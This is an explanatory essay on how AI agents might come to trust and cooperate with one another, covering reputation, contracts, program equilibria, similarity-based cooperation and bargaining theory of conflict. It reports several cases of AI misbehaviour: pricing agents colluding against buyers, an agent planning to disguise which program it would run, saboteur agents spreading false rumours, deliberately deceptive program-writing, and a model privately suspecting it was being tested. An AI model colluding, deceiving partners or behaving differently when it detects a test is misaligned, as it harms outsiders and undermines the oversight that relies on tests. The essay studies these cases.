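In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in legibility, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and how to respond. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under a reputation system, the agent gets a list of past encounters and must work out what they imply. Models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

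The agents in the experiment also had no shared norm for judging those histories, whereas in the proof everyone applies the Standing norm and so agrees on who deserves punishment. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a player that had defected in the previous round. If they made no exception for justified punishment, one defection could set off others throughout the population. Models also cooperated less with players that had just cooperated than with players that had no history, although a good record is supposed to earn cooperation.

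This explanation fits the poor result for higher-order information, which helps only agents that know how to use it. But it remains a conjecture until someone repeats the experiment with an agreed norm. It is harder to explain why reputation tended to work better in the prisoner's dilemma when another round was less likely, since agents then had less reason to protect their records.

The scores also depend on design choices. Because the players voted on proposed contracts, one good contract was enough for the whole group, and a weak model could benefit from a strong model's design. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Under repetition, by contrast, each model had to come up with a good strategy by itself. Tewolde therefore treats the scores as results for specific implementations rather than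 for the four mechanisms in general.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one kind and needed the other two. An agent could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing, and the researchers added 16 programmed cheaters during the simulation. Honest agents did best with mediation, averaging a total of 1,556, compared with 1,209 under no formal mechanism, 1,130 under contracts and 1,105 under public reputation scores.

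Contracts failed there because they made trading cumbersome. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they traded freely. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice as much as a unit of goods. Reputation scores added little because every agent already remembered how each partner had behaved.

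Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In a later test, they replaced the programmed cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage the market, and the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent. They think the saboteurs added useful trade, but the rise could also be chance variation between runs. If so, contracts and reputation may not have been worse than nothing. Mediation's lead of 29 per cent is more convincing.

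The most damaging saboteurs cited real trades that anyone could check, then falsely claimed that a partner was secretly saving its best offers for someone else. Together with a flood of bait offers, these claims lowered honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent. Even a mediator that can guarantee a trade goes through can't refute a rumour about a partner's motives.

Mediation was free in both experiments. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises such comparisons for largely ignoring the cost of the mechanisms.

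### What each mechanism takes for granted

Each mechanism replaces some of the trust between A and B with trust in something else:

| Mechanism | Identity | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | A must recognise B when they meet again | A and B see each other's moves | None |
| **Reputation** | Every agent keeps one identity with all its partners | Strangers see past moves and the reasons for them | None |
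| **Mediation** | Needed only during the interaction | The mediator knows who has delegated | The mediator controls the delegated actions |
| **Contracts** | The parties stay reachable until they have paid | Someone can tell whether a party kept the terms | Someone can make a party pay |

Software agents often lack all of these. Anthropic writes that they enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". When its agents settled the fight over the backend with a tournament, only the losers' own willingness bound them to the result.

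By 2026, developers had begun to build some of the missing parts. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes three. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets programs pay one another over the web. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registers of agents' identities, reputations and validated work. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, adds escrow. The client deposits the payment before the work begins, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets it or the client gets it back. Escrow resembles mediation in that neither side can take the money on its own, but both sides depend on the evaluator's honesty and judgement.

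Such systems remain vulnerable because an agent can often abandon its name and easily register a new one. Suppose that newcomers start with a clean record and that registering a new name lowers an agent's payoff by k. An agent that cheats in every round and then changes its name earns 3 − k per round, compared with 2 for an honest agent. Reputation therefore deters it only if k is at least 1.

Agents can discourage cheaters from returning under new names by refusing to cooperate with newcomers at first. At δ = 0.8, an established honest agent has an expected payoff of 10. An agent that cheats whenever it can and then starts again under a new name expects 10.6 if newcomers face one round of distrust and 9.1 if they face two, so the second round makes honesty the better strategy. But honest newcomers must also go through both rounds, and lose 1.8 each on average. Where new names are easy to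 get, agents may therefore have good reason not to trust a stranger straight away.

Gatta and colleagues emphasise that a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat, because it attracts larger jobs and so gives the agent more to steal. An agent that expects 10 from staying honest, and 1 per round after being caught, would cheat for a single gain of more than 6. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider stakes, deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stake above 1 would deter even an agent that changed its name every round, as long as someone always detected the defection. They warn that larger stakes also make honest work more expensive.

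An enforcer can only enforce a contract between agents if it knows what they agreed. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of establishing this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares by paying chips, and each had to rely on the other for colours it lacked. In one version, a judge model turned their agreement into a structured contract, and a program made each promised payment automatically. In the other, the judge reread the whole negotiation whenever an agent moved and decided whether the agreement covered that move. Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. A contract in code leaves less room for dispute, but one in ordinary language can cover situations nobody foresaw, provided the judge reads it correctly.

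Ordinary legal tools can help when automatic enforcement fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements name arbitrators and allow time to cancel large commitments, but notes that such remedies work only at human speed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tools for undoing an agent's actions. It leaves open when the law should enforce agents' commitments, and whether private companies would build enough of these systems unless required to.

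### When trust between agents harms outsiders

All these mechanisms help agents reach outcomes the agents themselves prefer. The theorem doesn't include the interests of anyone who isn't a player, so it applies equally to a price cartel and to two agents that stop sabotaging each other.

Anthropic's pricing agents colluded with or without a private channel. Three to eight sellers each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profits. In this kind of market, known as Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down to roughly the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without one, they used the public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

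Repetition can explain how sellers collude without talking. Suppose n sellers share a profit equally, and one that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round, after which a price war leaves nobody with any profit. By the same calculation as for A and B, each seller keeps its price high if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers need at least a 67 per cent chance of another round, and eight need 87.5 per cent. Sellers can monitor each other through the listings board, which shows at once who has cut their price.

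Anthropic doesn't report how far above wholesale the prices ended up, or whether the agents feared retaliation. Similar agents may also have chosen the same prices because they reasoned alike. Either way, banning private messages between sellers would not have protected the buyers.

A market operator could instead delay when sellers see one another's prices, while still showing them to buyers immediately. If an undercutter could profit for three rounds before the others reacted, three sellers would need an 87 per cent chance of another round to sustain the cartel. The delay would have less effect if sellers noticed their falling sales sooner. Delay would also weaken honest cooperation. If A and B could each cheat for three rounds before the other noticed, they would need a 79 per cent chance of another round to sustain cooperation, up from 50 per cent.

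## Can agents trust each other by inspecting one another?

Agents can trust each other by inspection if each can read the other's program and be sure that this is the program that will run. Cooperation can then be rational even between strangers in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, without a contract or a mediator. Some software agents could show each other exactly how they will decide, which people can't do.

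### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for this idea in 2004. Each principal submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then outputs a move, rather than choosing a move directly. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that this could describe smart contracts, or language models whose "programs" are the prompts people give them.

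In the earlier prisoner's dilemma on A and B's server, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both principals submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each agent gets 2. If B's principal submits any other program, A's CliqueBot defects, and B gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so B's principal can't do better by switching. The same is true for A's principal, so the two CliqueBots are an equilibrium.

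Here a change in A's program also changes B's move, so the usual argument for defection, which assumes that B's move stays the same when A's changes, doesn't apply. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a principal facing a program that always defects can't get a payoff above 1.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many other outcomes in equilibrium. These include any payoffs the agents can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimise its payoff. That minimum is 1 in this game. In one such equilibrium, B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives A 2.4 and B 1.2.

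CliqueBot is also fragile. If B's programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, the two programs are no longer identical, and both defect. A principal could add a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones to trust, and the programs still couldn't assess one that wasn't on the list.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

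Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs proof of the other's cooperation first. The theorem applies to proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. Let □p mean "there is a proof of p in this system". If the system can prove that □p implies p, then it can prove p.

Let a be the statement that A's FairBot cooperates with B's, and b the statement that B's cooperates with A's. The argument runs as follows, with → for "implies" and ∧ for "and":

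1. A's program cooperates if there is a proof of b, so □b → a. Likewise, □a → b. The system can prove both statements by examining the code.
2. Together they give (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b).
3. A proof of "a and b" provides a proof of each part, so □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
5. This is what Löb's theorem requires, with "a and b" in place of p. The system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
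6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both do.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also stop searching at some maximum proof length, as long as it is large enough.

A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds more trusting but does worse. If two of these programs meet, the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped shows that both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when one of these programs meets a FairBot with a limited search. Swapping the two words turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the words alike, so the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 3 while the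 trusting program gets 0.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against them. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. This lowers the pair's combined payoff from 4 to 3, so only PrudentBot's principal benefits.

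Proof is hard to use in practice. Duclaux and colleagues established their results by reasoning about the programs, because running the searches would take too much computation. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent could instead run the other's program and see what it does. But if both agents do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions one convention for such cases, which is to count a program that never finishes as having defected.

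Caspar Oesterheld found a way to end the regress in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both agents always cooperate. If ε is 5 per cent, each runs a chain of 19 simulations on average.

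A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 3 when that program cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average is therefore 1 + 2ε, which is no more than the 2 it could get by cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. When ε is 5 per cent, the defector averages 1.1. Reducing ε to 1 per cent would lower this to 1.02, but the average chain would grow to 99 simulations.

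The nested simulations resemble rounds of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The limit of 1/2 matches the earlier result that A and B need at least a 50 per cent chance of another round.

The method fails with three players if each simulates both of the others. With ε at 5 per cent, each program starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so there are more than 600 at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

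### Can language models read a strategy?

Programs used to be poor at interpreting unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models probably do better. But people wrote these strategies to play well, not to mislead readers, so the results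 are weak evidence of how well models can predict what hostile code will do.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some copies to deceive when it helped. Only these agents often wrote misleading programs, yet they didn't score much higher than their opponents. In a simulation of evolution based on the prisoner's dilemma results, however, populations of deceptive agents were stable, as were populations of cooperative ones.

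It is unclear how much the visible code contributed. Each program played ten rounds, so it could also respond to the opponent's earlier moves. After the first version, the agents' programs used the opponent's code much less and relied on the history of play.

Glass tested strategies written in ordinary language. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all, and can read the other player's strategy first. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies and made the decisions. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with any strategy that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last. The ranking depends on which strategies took part.

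This method tolerates differences in wording that would stop CliqueBot from cooperating, but the interpreter can misclassify a cooperative strategy as selfish. With the payoffs Glass assumes, an agent gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. It can therefore lose more when others misread its strategy than when it misreads theirs.

### Why an honest agent may refuse inspection

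Full openness can reveal weaknesses as well as intentions. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. The first doesn't know how strong the second is, so it may offer too little to prevent a war. An inspection would reveal the second country's strength, but also its weak point.

Suppose the weak point is in one of two places, and the first country would gain 2 by attacking the right one and lose 3 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection, a surprise attack would lose 0.5 on average, so the first country has no reason to attack. After an inspection, an attack would gain 2 for certain. The second country may therefore refuse inspectors even though it is strong and would like to prove it. An agent on a shared server has the same problem if the files that would prove its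 good intentions also contain its passwords.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other's program will do the same and then carry out an agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other agent. The first country's program is fixed before it learns where to aim, so it can't use that information to launch a surprise attack.

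DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it and withheld their information. The proof assumes that agents can't fake what they disclose. They describe the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. An agent would have a simpler solution if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point.

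### Similarity as partial inspection

An agent that can't read another's program may still know how similar the two programs are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies this case. Each program receives only a number that measures how much it differs from the other. If both cooperate when the number is small, as a more tolerant version of CliqueBot would, then a principal who substitutes a defecting program risks raising the number and losing the other program's cooperation.

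Agents can also reason directly from similarity. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability b, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then gives A an expected payoff of 2b, while defecting gives it 1, so cooperation is better if b is above 1/2. If A instead believes that B will otherwise do the opposite of what A does, cooperation is better only if b is above 3/4.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence of what B will do, but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice doesn't affect B's and defecting earns one unit more whatever B does. In the model by Oesterheld and co-authors, the dispute matters less to a principal choosing a program, because that choice does affect the measured difference and therefore the other program's move.

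In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models never cooperated at a similarity of 0 per cent and always did at 100 per cent, and their switch was complete somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of cases at a similarity of 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. The researchers collected only ten decisions at each level.

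Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and random coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the score reflected only chance. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but at 100 per cent similarity DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

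The researchers also calculated real similarity scores. When they measured how often models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low, and the models averaged 1.02 points, barely more than mutual defection earns. When the models judged their own similarity from one another's answers and reasoning on the same exam, the scores were high, and the models averaged 1.62 points. The scores were higher even though the models were no more alike. An exploiter could take advantage of this by presenting a false score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

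### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All these methods fail if an agent can show one program and run another. An agent in the shared-backend experiment planned to do something similar by passing its Rust program off as the TypeScript version.

Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each principal can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the principal wants. They prove that, without randomising, programs can then support only those equilibria of the ordinary game in which no one randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

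Inspection can still work when it's imperfect. Suppose a hidden switch to a defecting program goes unnoticed with probability r. Switching earns 3 if unnoticed and 1 if noticed, or 1 + 2r on average, so an agent does at least as well by staying honest as long as r is at most 1/2. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues also found that cooperation generally increased as programs had more information about one another, except over narrow ranges where they had very little.

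In a stag hunt the problem is milder still, because an agent gains nothing by secretly defecting against a partner that trusts it.

Smart contracts come closest to meeting the requirement, because anyone can read the code that a public blockchain will execute. A language model's visible prompt only partly determines its behaviour, and its weights are hard to interpret. Another agent could test the model instead, but Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the model can't distinguish them from real encounters. Mythos 5 suspected it was being graded without writing this down, which suggests that a model may recognise a test.

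*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code or commitment strategies, and that their commitments may be incompatible. Strategies in ordinary language would be easier to share, but agents would occasionally misread them.

### Threats and incompatible demands

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it can't break it or would lose by breaking it. Visible programs can make both promises and threats credible. In the equilibrium where A gets 2.4 and B gets 1.2, A in effect uses its program to threaten to defect unless B accepts a bad deal. B accepts because it would get only 1 if it refused.

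B's principal can protect itself by submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that always cooperate in return. A would then get 1 if it kept its demand and 2 if it dropped the demand. This works if A's principal sees or expects B's program before fixing its own. If both have already committed, A's threat and B's refusal leave each with 1.

The same thing can happen when the agents must agree on how to divide the server's computing time, and plan X favours A while plan Y favours B. If A's program always chooses X and B's always chooses Y, both agents get nothing, even though each can read the other's program perfectly.

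Safe Pareto improvements are a proposed remedy. They change the agents' instructions or the game so that every agent does at least as well as it would have otherwise, however the original dispute would have ended. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the last condition with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play a game of chicken and giving them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would have played, so neither option is a safe improvement on the other.

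*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs such improvements through "renegotiation". On the server, each principal could keep its original program but add a clause. If the other program has the same clause and the two original programs would choose different plans, both agents run half their jobs instead. Suppose this is worth 1 to each:

| What the original programs choose | Payoffs without the clause | Payoffs with the clause |
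|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Both choose Y | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Different plans | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent loses in any row, so nobody has to predict which one will occur. If only one program contains the clause, the clause has no effect, so adding it doesn't expose an agent to exploitation.

The guarantee holds only if the clause doesn't change what the original programs choose. Suppose A would have accepted plan Y to avoid getting nothing. If a clash now gives it 1, A may hold out for plan X, and B's payoff could fall from 3 to 1. Each original program must therefore choose as though a clash still meant getting nothing, and the other side must be able to check this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes the related assumption that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way.

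The agents also need to agree on what replaces the clash. If one replacement gave A a payoff of 1.5 and B a payoff of 1, and another reversed those payoffs, each agent would prefer a different replacement. Unless both programs specify the same one, the original clash still happens.

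## Do more capable agents coordinate better?

More capable agents tend to coordinate better when the obstacle is a mistake, such as misjudging a partner or overlooking a clash. Greater capability helps less when the obstacle is an incentive, because a better reasoner also sees more clearly when it could gain by defecting. Some researchers nevertheless expect advanced AI systems to be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Allan Dafoe calls this the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as people.)

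### The optimistic argument

The case for optimism has four steps:

1. Fighting uses up resources, so some settlement would leave both sides better off than a fight.
2. Capable agents know this.
3. They can therefore find such a settlement and agree to it.
4. Both sides will keep the agreement.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that the first step holds under fairly weak assumptions. Suppose A and B must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

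More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what A and B would each lose by fighting, whoever wins, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a peaceful split to fighting if A's share is between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range exists whenever fighting causes such losses, even if one side is much stronger. The proof assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. If they can't divide it, they could still draw lots, or one side could take it and compensate the other.

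Fearon then asked why rational leaders would ever miss this range. He found two convincing answers, which apply to the third and fourth steps.

### Private information

If A and B are each certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Perfectly rational agents with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Less rational agents may also disagree because the situation is too complex for them. Greater capability should reduce disagreement caused by complexity, but it doesn't reveal what the other agent is keeping secret.

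Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army. It couldn't correct Russia's estimate just by saying it was strong, because the Russians had no reason to believe that, and revealing its war plan might have ruined the plan.

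A fight can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B know that each has an even chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B $10 or $40. B will accept any offer of at least $40 in the first case and at least $10 in the second. A can make only one offer:

| A's offer to B | If fighting costs B $10 | If fighting costs B $40 | A's average if the second case is 70% likely |
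|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | A keeps $60 | A keeps $60 | $60 |
| $10 | They fight, worth $30 to A | A keeps $90 | $72 |

A does better on average with the low offer, so the two fight 30 per cent of the time even though neither has made a mistake. B could announce that fighting would cost it only $10, but it would want A to believe this whether or not it was true. Fearon shows that in a game of this kind, an announcement that costs nothing to make leaves the risk of war unchanged, unless A chooses among its demands at random. In July 1914, German leaders gave little weight to Russia's warnings because they expected bluster.

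### Inability to commit

Even agents that know everything about each other may be unable to trust a settlement. Suppose whichever of A and B attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60, so each side would need at least $60 to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to divide. With these costs, no split is stable if the first attacker's chance of winning is above 70 per cent. Repeating the game doesn't help if the first attack permanently eliminates the victim.

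A coming change in strength can have the same effect. Suppose that A and B divide $100 on each of three days, and that the winner of a fight takes all the money from then on. They are equally strong today, but tonight A will receive an upgrade that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent:

- If B attacks today, it expects 0.5 × 300 − 20 = $130.
- If B waits, a fight tomorrow will be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 20 = $0 to it, so A can keep everything on the last two days.
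- Even if A gives B all of today's money, B gets only $100 by waiting, so it attacks.

An equal split on all three days would give each $150, which both prefer to a fight. But A can't commit to sharing equally once it is stronger. B attacks because it expects to do badly under peace, even if it doesn't fear that A will ever attack. Fearon points out that the side about to grow stronger may gain by limiting its new strength. Here, A would do better to refuse the upgrade if B could verify the refusal.

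Fearon doubts that two states would go to war if each wanted to attack only because it expected the other to. He thinks they could easily settle such a stag hunt by talking. Baliga and Sjöström's agents can't always do so, because they don't know which of the others are hostile.

### When capable agents would still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extend Fearon's list. Fearon assumes that the sides will reach an efficient equilibrium if there is one, but rational agents can fail to do so if they don't know each other's strategies. Clifton and his co-authors therefore add miscoordination. They also consider agents for which conflict isn't costly at all:

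| Cause of conflict | Example | What greater capability could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | A doesn't know what fighting would cost B | B might be able to prove it |
| **Inability to commit** | B attacks before A's upgrade | A might be able to bind itself to share |
| **Miscoordination** | Both commit to demands that can't be met together | Agents could add fallback rules, but may still choose incompatible demands |
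| **Preferences that favour conflict** | An agent values its rival's losses | It might pursue those preferences more effectively |

The authors believe that the first three causes cover every case of costly conflict between rational agents, apart from a few implausible ones, though their argument is informal.

They also give reasons for optimism about the first two. An advanced agent could let others inspect a copy of itself until they understood its commitments. Two agents could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Either method would go beyond the program inspection current agents can manage.

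Clifton and colleagues see three limits to this optimism. An agent may take so long to make itself transparent that it falls behind its rivals. Agents may learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to make their promises verifiable. And some agents may be so complex that nobody can predict what they would fight over without simulating them, which takes a lot of computing power.

Partial progress could make things worse. If an agent's threats become more believable, it may make more of them. The losses from the threats it carries out may then outweigh the benefit of the conflicts its promises prevent. Clifton and colleagues say their institute's unpublished modelling supports this concern.

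Greater intelligence does not by itself remove a taste for conflict either. If each agent in the $100 dispute counts every dollar the other receives as a loss of 50 cents, the range of acceptable splits for A narrows from $30–70 to about $43–57. Training could produce such preferences by rewarding agents for outperforming their opponents, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming a rival at some cost to itself. Removing that reward may therefore reduce conflict more than making the agent more intelligent would.

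In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish miscoordination, which they expect to become less of a problem as agents improve, from conflict, which they think may persist because it comes from the agents' incentives. This is compatible with the view of Clifton's group that capable agents may still miscoordinate, because the group uses "miscoordination" more broadly, to include rivals committing to incompatible demands.

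### An early experiment with larger networks

Some older experiments support the idea that capability can help or hurt, depending on the incentives. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained pairs of agents in two simple video games for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when one caught it.

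Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because they could learn the harder skill that each game rewarded. In Gathering, aiming at a rival is harder than just collecting apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The result illustrates that greater capability can increase either aggression or cooperation, depending on the game, but it is weak evidence about current models because these agents were tiny by today's standards and used no language.

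### Reasoning models that cooperate less

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The models play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, each once. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one on A and B's server, multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, four players each choose whether to contribute 100 points to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from its own contribution.

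The researchers ran each model 100 times per game. The table shows how often it cooperated:

| Ordinary version → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

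Most of these comparisons involve separately trained models, which may differ in more than how they reason. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the researchers only turned on extended thinking, and cooperation dropped only slightly. Li and Shirado also found a much larger drop when they made GPT-4o reason in steps in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent with 15 steps, and asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

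A model that defects in a single round after reasoning about the game has understood the payoffs. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to leave out the points that players started each round with, since perfect cooperation would add 4,000 points to a group's starting points over ten rounds, and o1's cooperation rate of about 20 per cent would add roughly 800. The gap is much smaller if the starting points are counted, with the o1 groups earning about 60 per cent as much as the GPT-4o groups.

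In mixed groups, the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o by letting GPT-4o contribute. GPT-4o then cooperated less over time, while o1 cooperated somewhat more. Groups with two agents of each model began with 57.5 per cent cooperation and ended below 50 per cent. A user who switched to o1 could therefore gain at first, even though everyone earned less if the whole group switched.

### More reasoning, more punishment

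Agents might cooperate more if they could punish those that don't. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was divided equally. A punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward moved one token from one agent to another.

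With the extra tokens provided for sanctions, each agent would get 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
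| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The first two are ordinary models and contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But the last three rows show that when o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose and its payoff fell. On the scale from 40 to 52, an average contribution of 12.6 tokens should yield 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5, but the agents got only 37. Most of the missing tokens probably went on punishment, since each punishment destroys four tokens and o3-mini punished more, relative to rewarding, at higher effort. Some of the results varied widely, so the trend is only suggestive. If it is real, reasoning made these agents more willing to contribute and to enforce contributions, but they lost more tokens through enforcement than they gained from it.

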